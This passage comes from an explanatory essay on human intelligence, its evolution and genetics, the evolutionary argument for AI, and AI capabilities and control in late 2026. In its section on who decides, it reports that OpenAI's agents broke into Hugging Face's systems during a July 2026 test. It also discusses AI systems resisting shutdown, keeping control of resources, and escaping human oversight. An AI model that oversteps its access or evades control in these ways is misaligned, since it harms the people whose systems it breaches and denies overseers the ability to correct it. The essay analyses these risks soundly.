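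In a larger sample born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade, about sixteen times as fast as the ancient rise. But the score explained only 3.74% of the variation in schooling, so a century of this decline predicts a loss of only about 25 days of education per person. Kong and his co-authors think the full genetic component could be falling two or three times as fast as the score, which would still put the loss at a matter of months.

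Nobody knows whether this will continue, and it varies from place to place. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (2025) found that selection on schooling worked in opposite directions in women and men, and it cites similar results from several Nordic countries.

Schooling is also an imperfect stand-in for intelligence, even today. *Genetic Overlap between General Cognitive Function and Schizophrenia*, a 2018 review, gives a genetic correlation of more than 0.70 between schooling and intelligence, which still leaves room for large differences. How much genes matter for schooling depends on the society. *Genetic effects on educational attainment in Hungary* found signs that genetic differences mattered somewhat more among people who graduated after the fall of Communism, though the sample was too small to be sure. If what a genetic score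 for schooling measures can change within one lifetime, the score is a very uncertain guide to people who lived 8,000 years ago.

### Have human brains been shrinking?

Many researchers believe that human brains have become smaller since the last ice age. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities*, a 2020 review, estimates the decrease at about 10%, or 100 to 150 ml, over the past 10,000 years. *Shrunken Social Brains?* (2021) adds that smaller bodies do not fully explain the decrease.

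In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues analysed 985 fossil and modern skulls and dated the fall in human brain size to only about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people in complex societies could rely on knowledge stored by the group and so needed smaller brains, as may have happened in some ants. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski replied in 2022 that the sample could not support this date. More than half the skulls came from the last hundred years, and only 23 came from the critical period between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. When they reanalysed the data, they found no fall in the past 30,000 years. DeSilva and colleagues answered in 2023 that brains had shrunk and that the open questions were when and why.

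Villmoare and Grabowski seem right about the date, since 23 skulls from scattered places cannot show a worldwide change. Whether brains have shrunk at all since the ice age is harder to settle, because the older samples are small too. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* bases its average for late Paleolithic people on 29 skulls, which range from 1,285 to 1,775 ml. The ancient DNA does not support a change caused by selection. Akbari and his co-authors found no trend in the polygenic score for brain volume, although they could have missed a weak one.

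A smaller brain would not necessarily be less intelligent. Estimates of the correlation between brain size and test scores in living people range from about 0.24 to 0.4, so size accounts for at most 16% of the variation in scores. Men's brains are on average about 10% larger than women's, a difference about as large as the disputed fall in human brain size, yet men and women have nearly the same average IQ.

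### Choosing among embryos

People could try to raise intelligence deliberately instead of waiting for natural selection. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation often have several embryos to choose from, and clinics can read the DNA of each. In a 2014 paper on embryo selection, Shulman and Bostrom assumed that inherited potential for IQ would vary among a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. If a clinic could measure this potential perfectly, it could choose the best of ten embryos, which would be 11.5 points above the couple's average.

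Shai Carmi's group, with Ehud Karavani as first author, estimated in 2019 that clinics using existing polygenic scores could achieve a gain of about 2.5 IQ points. For height, they compared the scores with the actual heights of grown children in large families. In most of those families, the child with the highest score was not the tallest.

The two estimates use the same formula but assume different levels of genetic knowledge. The gain equals the standard deviation of predicted IQ among the embryos, times the number of standard deviations by which the best of *n* random draws exceeds the average. If a genetic score explains a fraction *r*² of the population's variation in IQ, this standard deviation is about 15 × √(*r*²/2), because genetic variance among siblings is about half that of the population. If *r*² is 5%, it is 2.4 points.

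| Embryos | Gain with perfect knowledge | Gain if the score explains 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 7.7 |

Increasing the number of embryos from ten to a hundred adds only 2.3 points in the last column, while a better score could triple the gain from ten embryos.

Companies now claim to have better scores. In October 2024, The Guardian reported that the start-up Heliospect Genomics was promising customers a gain of more than six IQ points from choosing among ten embryos. By the formula above, that would require a score that explains about 14% of the differences in IQ. That may be possible, but the score would have to work among siblings, where predictions are usually weaker. One reason is that parents with high scores tend to give their children more books and better schools, which makes the scores look more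 accurate in the general population.

Repeated selection could raise IQ much more. Shulman and Bostrom considered growing eggs and sperm from an embryo's stem cells, combining them into new embryos and selecting again, repeating the process over several generations in a laboratory. They estimated that ten rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos would add at most 130 IQ points, with diminishing returns. Biologists have bred mice from eggs made from stem cells, but doing this in humans is still experimental.

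In theory, intelligence could rise far above the current human range. Suppose 1,000 variants affect a trait equally, each is present in half of all gene copies, and their effects simply add up. A person with the better version of every one would then be √2,000, or about 45, standard deviations above the average. That number isn't realistic, because the effects would surely stop adding up long before then. But breeders have gone far beyond the natural range in other animals. Meat chickens in 2005 grew more than four times as fast as those of 1957, though they also had more leg and heart problems. Breeding people for extreme intelligence could have similar harmful side effects, as the evolutionary optimality challenge would predict.

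The strongest single variant in Kong's data explained only 0.10% of the differences in schooling, which also fits the challenge. If one common mutation could make people much cleverer without any drawback, selection would probably have spread it to everyone long ago.

### One brain and many

Schooling and better living conditions have had a much larger effect than any of these genetic changes. Average scores on IQ tests rose by about three points a decade in many countries during much of the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to explain. The gain Karavani's team predicted from choosing an embryo is smaller than one decade of that rise. ZME Science quotes Kari Stefansson, the senior author of the Icelandic study, who pointed out that education levels had risen for decades despite the selection against the variants. He said that people control the education system and can continue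 to improve it.

An individual's ability is therefore different from a civilisation's. A child born 50,000 years ago and adopted today could presumably learn algebra, even though no adult of that time knew any. The difference comes from cumulative culture, including writing, universities and a division of labour in which nobody has to understand everything. Humanity's ability to reason can keep growing this way even if human brains never change.

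But a thousand people do not add up to one brain a thousand times as large, because they can't share information as quickly as the parts of a brain can. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the brain's two halves, whereas speech carries about 39 bits per second in all 17 languages that Christophe Coupé and colleagues measured in 2019. Writing lets more people share an idea, but each reader still takes it in at a similar pace, and some ideas can't be used until one person understands the whole of them.

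## Does human evolution show that machines can match us?

A machine would not have the slow neurons and narrow birth canal that limit human brains, but people would first have to build one that reasons. Some philosophers and engineers argue that human evolution shows this can be done. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. This is a good reason to think such machines are possible, but a weaker reason to think they are easy to build. Engineers have since made most of their progress by training machines on what people have written, rather than by imitating evolution.

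### The argument from evolution

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the argument in 1976. In a passage that Shulman and Bostrom quote, he compared intelligence with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the argument two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, people can probably produce it too, before long.

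Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries, barring disasters or a decision to stop. He also suggested adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. Anyone who thinks evolution needed divine help or extraordinary luck will then reject the first premise, and the second becomes easier to accept.

The comparison with flight supports the second premise, since aeroplanes work without flapping their wings. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, adds that nuclear fission and supersonic flight are hard for evolution but fairly easy for a modern civilisation. But no engineer has built a machine that repairs and copies itself as a weed does. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report on when AI might transform the economy, cites a brief comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts,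 which found that the human versions tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Engineers can therefore match only some of evolution's products, and the argument needs a reason to think intelligence is one of them.

### Two versions

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of the argument. Both assume that producing human intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution, meaning that it would also happen on most other planets with life.

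According to the argument from problem difficulty, if evolution, a blind search, found human intelligence without extraordinary luck, workable designs for a mind can't be extremely rare. Building one is then not extremely difficult, so engineers will probably do it before too long. The argument doesn't specify how they will do it.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms does specify a method. An evolutionary algorithm makes many copies of a program with random changes, keeps the copies that do best on some test, and repeats. If computers soon become fast enough to run as much selection as our ancestors went through, they should produce similar results.

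Shulman and Bostrom grant that engineers will before too long solve any problem that is not extremely difficult. That seems generous, because a moderately difficult problem can still take a very long time. Chalmers himself notes that pioneers of one AI method after another made optimistic predictions that failed.

The step from "evolution produced intelligence" to "engineers can too" is more doubtful. It assumes that engineers are good at finding designs, and evolution provides no evidence of that. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that too much confidence in engineers makes the argument pointless, because someone who believes that engineers can solve even extremely difficult problems has no need to ask how hard intelligence was to evolve.

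### How much computing would a rerun take?

The argument from evolutionary algorithms is easier to check, because it depends on a quantity we can roughly estimate. Shulman and Bostrom counted only the work done by nervous systems, since engineers already have computers and electricity and don't need to reinvent the cell. They started with about 10¹⁹ living insects and assumed each had 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, which is more than most insects have. They then multiplied the resulting 10²⁴ neurons by ten to allow for all other animals. Humans hardly affect the total, since before farming there were fewer than ten million people, with under 10¹⁸ neurons altogether.

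Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year means running these 10²⁵ neurons a billion times faster than real time. The number of operations per second this requires depends on how detailed each simulated neuron has to be, where an operation is one simple calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication.

| Type of simulation | Operations per neuron per simulated second | Operations per second for the whole rerun |
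|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as units | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Electrically realistic neurons | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ |
| Neurons modelled in many separate parts | 1 to 12 billion | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations a second. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one should be 10³⁴, a thousand times higher. The correction strengthens their conclusion that a century of hardware progress would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶ operations a second, and they estimated that computing power grew tenfold every 6.7 years. At that rate, computers would reach 10³¹ after about 100 years and 10³⁴ after about 120.

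These figures are in operations per second, whereas estimates for training AI systems are usually in total operations. A year has about 32 million seconds, so the complete year-long rerun would take between 3 × 10⁴¹ and 4 × 10⁵¹ operations.

Cotra made a similar estimate, which she called the evolution anchor. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that she treated the brain as a "proof of concept", so the amount of computing that "trained" it should be enough to train a machine. She took the typical ancestor to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm, and assumed that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time, each performing about 10,000 operations a second. Over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, that makes 10⁴¹ operations. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of her forecast, gives this anchor as 10⁴⁵, but Cotra's report has 10⁴¹.

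Her total is close to the low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, partly because two differences cancel out. A nematode has about 300 neurons, so she counted about one-thirtieth as many neurons as they did, but she assumed about thirty operations a second for each neuron, while their least compute-intensive simulation uses one.

| | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020 | about 10²³ |
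| One human brain from birth to age 32 (Cotra) | about 10²⁴ |
| Training Grok 4, a language model from 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ |
| All animal brains since the first neurons (Cotra) | about 10⁴¹ |
| Rerunning evolution, from Shulman and Bostrom's inputs | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Even the least demanding rerun of evolution would therefore take about 200 trillion times as much computing as Grok 4's training used, by published estimates. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the computing available for training has grown about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, getting from Grok 4 to 10⁴¹ would take about 26 years. But part of the growth comes from companies spending more each year, which they could hardly keep up for that long.

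Engineers could also reduce the computation needed to rerun evolution. Much of natural selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune defenses against evolving parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. In a dangerous environment, an animal may die before it benefits from being clever. Engineers could select for reasoning alone, with tests that gradually become harder. Cotra adds that they could use far smaller populations, because the number of animals in nature depends on how many a habitat can feed.

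Shulman and Bostrom say that, for all anyone knows, the computation needed to rerun evolution could be cut by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Cutting it to the scale of Grok 4 would take about 15 orders of magnitude for the rerun that needs the least computation, and about 25 for the one that needs the most.

Neither estimate includes the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment, so the total might be higher. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's*, an online discussion, disputes how much this matters. Cotra allowed only 10,000 operations a second for each animal, so an environment that needed more than that per animal would more than double her total. Simple games might be enough, though, and they would need much less computation than realistic physics. Robots in the real world wouldn't need a simulated environment, but Shulman and Bostrom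 think that evolving intelligence this way could take millions of years, because robots can't live faster than real time. They conclude that the argument from evolutionary algorithms probably fails, which seems right for any computer that people could build soon.

### How lucky was evolution?

Both versions of the argument also assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence. Human existence is only weak evidence of this because of an observation selection effect. However rarely intelligence evolves, anyone who considers the question must live on a planet where it did. Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find their way. If sonar evolved on only 1% of planets with intelligent life, intelligent observers would probably not find it on their own planet, so finding it on Earth is good evidence that it evolves fairly easily.

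In one of Shulman and Bostrom's scenarios, human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Engineers rerunning evolution would then have to simulate about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ such planets, on average, to get one success. Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ operations is enough only if Earth was not that lucky. The self-indication assumption would practically rule this scenario out, but people who reject that assumption need other evidence to rule it out.

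The origin of life, complex cells and a planet with a stable climate may all have been wildly improbable, but nobody has to repeat any of them to build a thinking machine. Luck weakens the argument from human evolution only if it was needed to produce the design of brains.

The separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses, crows and elephants is some evidence that human intelligence was not an evolutionary fluke. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), agreed that observation selection does not undermine this evidence.

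Luck could still have mattered in two places. One is the nervous system that all these animals inherited. All eyes use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which a common ancestor already had. Similarly, all clever animals may depend on some improbable feature of early neurons, which the simplified neurons in a computer might lack. The other is the gap between crows and people. A crow's brain may work in a way that can't develop into human intelligence, just as making a chess program better at chess can't turn it into a scientist.

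The timing of evolution limits how much luck could have been involved in that second gap. Under Carter's model, probably at most one hard step has happened since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Shulman extends this limit to the whole period since the first primates appeared, 55 to 85 million years ago. If seven hard steps ended in the appearance of humans, the chance that another of them fell within the past 70 million years is about 9%.

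One hard step would still be enough to defeat the argument. If human language was that step, for example, engineers might build a machine as clever as a chimpanzee and get no further. We also can't detect every kind of luck from timing. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but the first kind to appear usually can't support human intelligence and keeps better kinds from evolving. Intelligence would then be rare, but on the few planets that got the right kind, it would appear no later than if it were common. Engineers are less likely to get stuck this way, because they can abandon a bad design and start again.

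Because of these doubts, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument only a secondary role in his reply and relied mainly on the possibility of brain emulation, a computer simulation of a brain detailed enough to behave as the brain does. If the brain is a machine and people learn to simulate it closely, the result will have human-level intelligence. This argument doesn't depend on whether human evolution was lucky, since engineers would copy a finished brain without repeating its history. It is the stronger argument that human-level machines are possible, though it doesn't show that people will be able to copy a brain any time soon.

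### Learning from people

So far, engineers have made most of their progress by training artificial neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable connections, rather than by rerunning evolution or copying a brain. They calculate how to adjust each connection to reduce the network's errors. In evolution, by contrast, changes arise at random and natural selection makes them more common over generations if they help animals leave more offspring.

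Cotra gives an example of how much less computing training can take than evolution. AlphaStar, a program from 2019 that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ operations to train. By her figures, the world's animals did more than that in one second. AlphaStar beat nearly all human players, but if training were no more efficient than evolution, it should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably like tiny jellyfish. By the same measure, training Grok 4 took about as much computing as 50 seconds of evolution.

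Progress in AI is better evidence of what engineers can achieve than the origin of humans is, because people would still be here to notice if the engineers had failed. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that better algorithms have made training about three times as efficient each year, whereas Cotra assumed an annual improvement of about 30%. This difference is the main reason her forecast, centred on the 2050s, now looks too late.

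But engineers had human writing and human judgments to train their models on, which evolution did not. GPT-3 learned to predict the next small piece of text from 300 billion such pieces, which Cotra estimates would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. The text contained arithmetic, arguments and computer programs that people had taken thousands of years to develop, so the model did not have to discover them. An early programming assistant, Deep TabNine, learned from about two million files of code. Developers also commonly have people rate a model's answers, then train it to give the answers people prefer.

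Computers relied on human examples even before language models. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, used thousands of games by chess masters to work out how much weight to give different features of a position. Twenty years later, AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. AlphaZero is an exception, but board games have fixed rules and a clear result, and nobody is known to have produced general reasoning this way. Many newer language models also practise on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. They can find solutions that nobody showed them, but they usually start from a model trained on human writing.

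AI systems are therefore not a second, independent origin of intelligence, because they draw too much on human intelligence. Neanderthals aren't one either, since they inherited their large brains from an ancestor they shared with modern humans. The success of AI can't show that intelligence would arise easily on a planet without people, but it does show that many abilities people acquired through evolution and culture can be passed on to a very different kind of physical system. That is enough for engineers, who have human writing to work with.

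A system can need human knowledge and still be intelligent, since people need it too. Evolution may also give babies useful expectations about faces, objects and the structure of language. Cotra suggests that this may be one reason machines need so much more experience than a child. Machines may have to learn some of these expectations from text.

A cleaner test would train machines in a simulated world without any human writing or human-made problems, and see whether they developed language and science. If they did, human-level intelligence would look much easier to reach from scratch. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the simulated world might have been too simple or the training too short.

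### From matching humans to exceeding them

Even if evolution showed that machines can match humans, it would not show that they can do better, since it has produced nothing more intelligent than people. Chalmers uses separate premises to argue that they can, including that AI will soon improve from human level to beyond it. He reasons that programmers can usually improve a program, and that people who create AI by training a network can train it for longer or find a better method. This reasoning doesn't apply to every way of creating AI. A perfect copy of a brain would be no cleverer than the original, though it could run on faster hardware.

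It would be a strange coincidence if human intelligence were exactly the highest level that engineers can reach, especially as food supply and childbirth impose some of the limits on human brains. This premise is therefore fairly plausible, at least for modest improvements.

Chalmers needs a further premise to get from machines somewhat more intelligent than humans to machines far more intelligent. He assumes that a more intelligent system is proportionately better at designing intelligent systems, so that each generation can improve on the last by at least as much as before. He acknowledges that returns might diminish instead. For example, if the first improvement is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow.

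In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he doubts that they will then improve themselves rapidly. He argues that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to over forty new drugs approved in the United States, and by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving at the same pace only because companies put far more people and money into the work. AI systems might provide that extra labour for AI research, but nothing in human evolution shows whether it would be enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

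## How far have machines already overtaken human reasoning?

Human evolution can't show whether AI systems will speed up AI research, but companies have started to measure how much of that research their systems do. Those measurements, along with tests of mathematics, programming and puzzle-solving, show that in late 2026 the best systems outdo most people, and sometimes experts, at problems whose answers someone can check. They do worse at work that needs judgment, such as choosing what to study, and people still decide what the systems work on.

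### Problems with definite answers

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The hardest ones, in Tier 4, resemble research problems. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on Tier 4, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* (2026). Probably no single mathematician could do as well, because the problems come from so many branches of mathematics. But each problem has a definite answer that a computer can check, and a mathematician had already decided it was worth solving, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can find a good problem itself.

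Success at mathematics also doesn't guarantee success at things people find easier. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about covering a network with loops. The same model at first scored low on ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that players get no instructions and have to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve every game, though any one person may not be able to solve them all.

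A model's score depends heavily on how much of its earlier work it retains. Under ARC Prize's standard conditions, a model keeps only the notes it selects, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. With software that also preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long histories, it scored 99.9%. A similar change had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. With that change, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level under the standard conditions.

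Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers discount Astra's higher score because it relied on software that rival developers can't use. That is a good reason to prefer the standard score when comparing models, but a weaker one when comparing Astra with people, who don't forget their own reasoning between moves. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so it seems to have caught up with people at these games. But the games are closed and deterministic, meaning the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. ARC Prize doesn't regard a perfect score on them as proof of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

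### Tasks that take people a week

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can do. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the model works on them.

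In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

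The exact length is uncertain, because METR mostly had to estimate how long people would take. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual differences between people, would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation.

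Some doublings of the time horizon also represent a larger gain in ability than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Progress has also been uneven across subjects. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming, where developers can reward correct answers automatically. On the fourth measure, models had five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, a kind of test that developers had not focused their training on. This measure showed no acceleration, but there was too little early data to rule one out.

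### Work without a checkable answer

METR's update also included tasks that need judgment. In one, models had to design new AI tests for METR's research. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports some progress on the design task, where METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model was clearly below it. METR has too few tasks of this kind to say how fast models are catching up.

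*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of its employees.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives more detailed figures for the company's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. It estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

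OpenAI's agents therefore probably succeed half the time on jobs of up to about three hours, compared with a working week on METR's tasks. The gap is similar at higher rates of success. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, with OpenAI's figure adjusted for unclear or impossible requests. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

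Part of this gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR's figures reflect the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction would leave the estimates three to four times too long, so messy real work seems to be harder for agents than tests are.

Agents can speed up research without doing whole projects alone. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was helping there. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, with AI responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's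 staff used the models mainly as assistants, not independent researchers. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR, however, was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause it.

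The best ideas still seem to come mostly from people. According to a Russian account of OpenAI's study, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), researchers who worked on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Some who worked on the first stage of training had developed solutions jointly with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Researchers may overrate their own contributions. One thought he was still better than agents at judging which ideas deserved attention, but he was not at all sure this would last.

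### Why there is no single ranking

A machine that was better than people at everything would clearly be more intelligent. When each is better at something, the answer depends on how much each ability counts. Suppose a machine scores 95 out of 100 on checkable problems and 30 on judgment, while a person scores 60 and 70. If checkable problems have weight *w* and judgment has weight 1 − *w*, their overall scores are:

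- Machine: 95*w* + 30(1 − *w*) = 30 + 65*w*
- Person: 60*w* + 70(1 − *w*) = 70 − 10*w*

The two are equal when *w* is about 0.53. The machine ranks higher if checkable problems get more weight than that, and the person does if they get less, so people who agree about every test result can still disagree about the ranking. Legg and Hutter's formula sets the weights by the simplicity of each environment, which may not be what people care about when they ask who reasons better.

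The management scholar Ethan Mollick calls present systems "jagged AGI" because they are superhuman in some areas and unreliable in others. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November 2026, is an example. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. That is one writer's impression, but it resembles the gap METR found between tasks that can be checked and tasks that need judgment.

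Reliability is a separate problem from difficulty. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new Astra answered 62.5% of questions about spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, its accuracy on a single attempt would be about 91%. That figure would matter more than the 62.5% to someone who can check the answers, but not to someone who has to trust the model every time.

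The answer also depends on which humans the machine is compared with. GPT-6 Astra is better at mathematics than nearly everyone, but dominance of reasoning belongs to humanity as a whole, which includes specialists in every subject and institutions that correct their mistakes. People also use AI, so a model that beats an unaided expert may still do worse than that expert working with it.

### Who decides

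High scores don't give a model control over money, computers or its own use. People at AI companies decide what to train their models for, who may use them and at what price. They can also withhold a model, as OpenAI did when it abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Even METR needed Anthropic's permission for its access to the company.

AI systems sometimes act against their owners' wishes. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was a serious failure of control, but people still decided what happened next. OpenAI says its safety research grew faster after it responded to the incident.

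People could also lose control while keeping their formal authority. According to the Russian account, agents do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per OpenAI researcher each day, up from 0.5. That is about 46 hours of work, far more than one person could check closely in a day. Researchers would also find it hard to return to working without agents. When asked what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, they gave a median answer of 40% of their team's headcount. A person who approves work without understanding it has less control than the company's rules give them, though none of this shows that agents set OpenAI's goals.

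For now, people can still choose whether to hand control to AI, and they are debating whether they should. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz opposes giving the future to AI but expects strong pressure to do so once superintelligence exists.

### What would show that human dominance had ended

Dominance of reasoning requires both ability and the power to decide. Humans would lose it if they lost either, but machines would not automatically gain it. If AI systems became the most capable reasoners but people still made the decisions, neither would be fully dominant.

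To test whether machines had become more capable than humans at reasoning, researchers could give the same open-ended projects to AI systems alone and to people working with those systems. The projects should last months, cover many fields and include the choice of what to investigate, and judges should not know who did the work. If adding people improved the results in almost no field, machines would be the more capable general reasoners. An early sign would be if METR's staff regularly preferred AI-designed tests to their colleagues' without knowing who had designed each one. The systems would also have to learn unfamiliar kinds of work as well as people do, since a machine that had practised every task in the experiment might fail at a new one.

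The clearest sign that machines had overtaken humans in power would be AI systems repeatedly preventing people with legal authority from changing an important decision. For example, those people might be unable to switch the systems off or to move money and computers to another purpose. A system that escaped for a few hours would be weaker evidence than one that kept control of large resources for months despite serious efforts to stop it.

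A quieter loss of power would be harder to detect. Managers who accept 99% of an AI system's recommendations may have surrendered control, or the recommendations may just be good. An organisation could find out by secretly inserting recommendations that clearly conflict with its aims. If managers approved those too, their approval would be little check on the system, and if the same were true across governments and large companies, human reasoning would no longer decide very much. If a few people instead used AI to overrule everyone else, most people would lose their power, but human reasoning would still decide what happens.

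## Is AI subject to natural selection?

People could lose control of AI without anyone choosing to hand it over, if the systems that spread most widely were also the hardest to control. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition will have roughly this effect. AI systems meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but so do dogs and wheat, which people have bred to suit themselves. The effect of selection on AI therefore depends largely on who controls which systems are copied.

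### What gets copied, and what varies

Hendrycks thinks AI will meet all three of Lewontin's conditions: variation, differences in reproduction, and inheritance.

Inheritance is the easiest condition to establish, because selection requires only some resemblance between one version and the next. A trained model is a large file of numbers that a computer can copy exactly. Developers also make new models by adjusting old ones, and even a model trained from scratch usually reuses earlier methods and data. A design can also spread without having offspring, as web browsers show. Internet Explorer lost its users to Google Chrome, and Microsoft retired it in 2022. Its replacement, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Chrome, so Chrome's design now spreads through a rival's product.

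AI systems vary because companies, armies and private users adapt models to their different needs. Hendrycks expects many systems to develop side by side, rather than one suddenly overtaking the rest. Some will spread further than others. A system can spread because it is useful, because it merely seems useful, or because it is so tightly built into an organisation that nobody can easily switch it off.

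Meeting the three conditions doesn't determine which traits will spread. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the central description of how traits evolve, shows why. Let *z* be a trait, such as how reliably a system stops when someone tells it to, and let *w* be the number of descendants the system leaves. From one generation to the next, the average of the trait changes by

Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* × Δ*z*) / *w̄*

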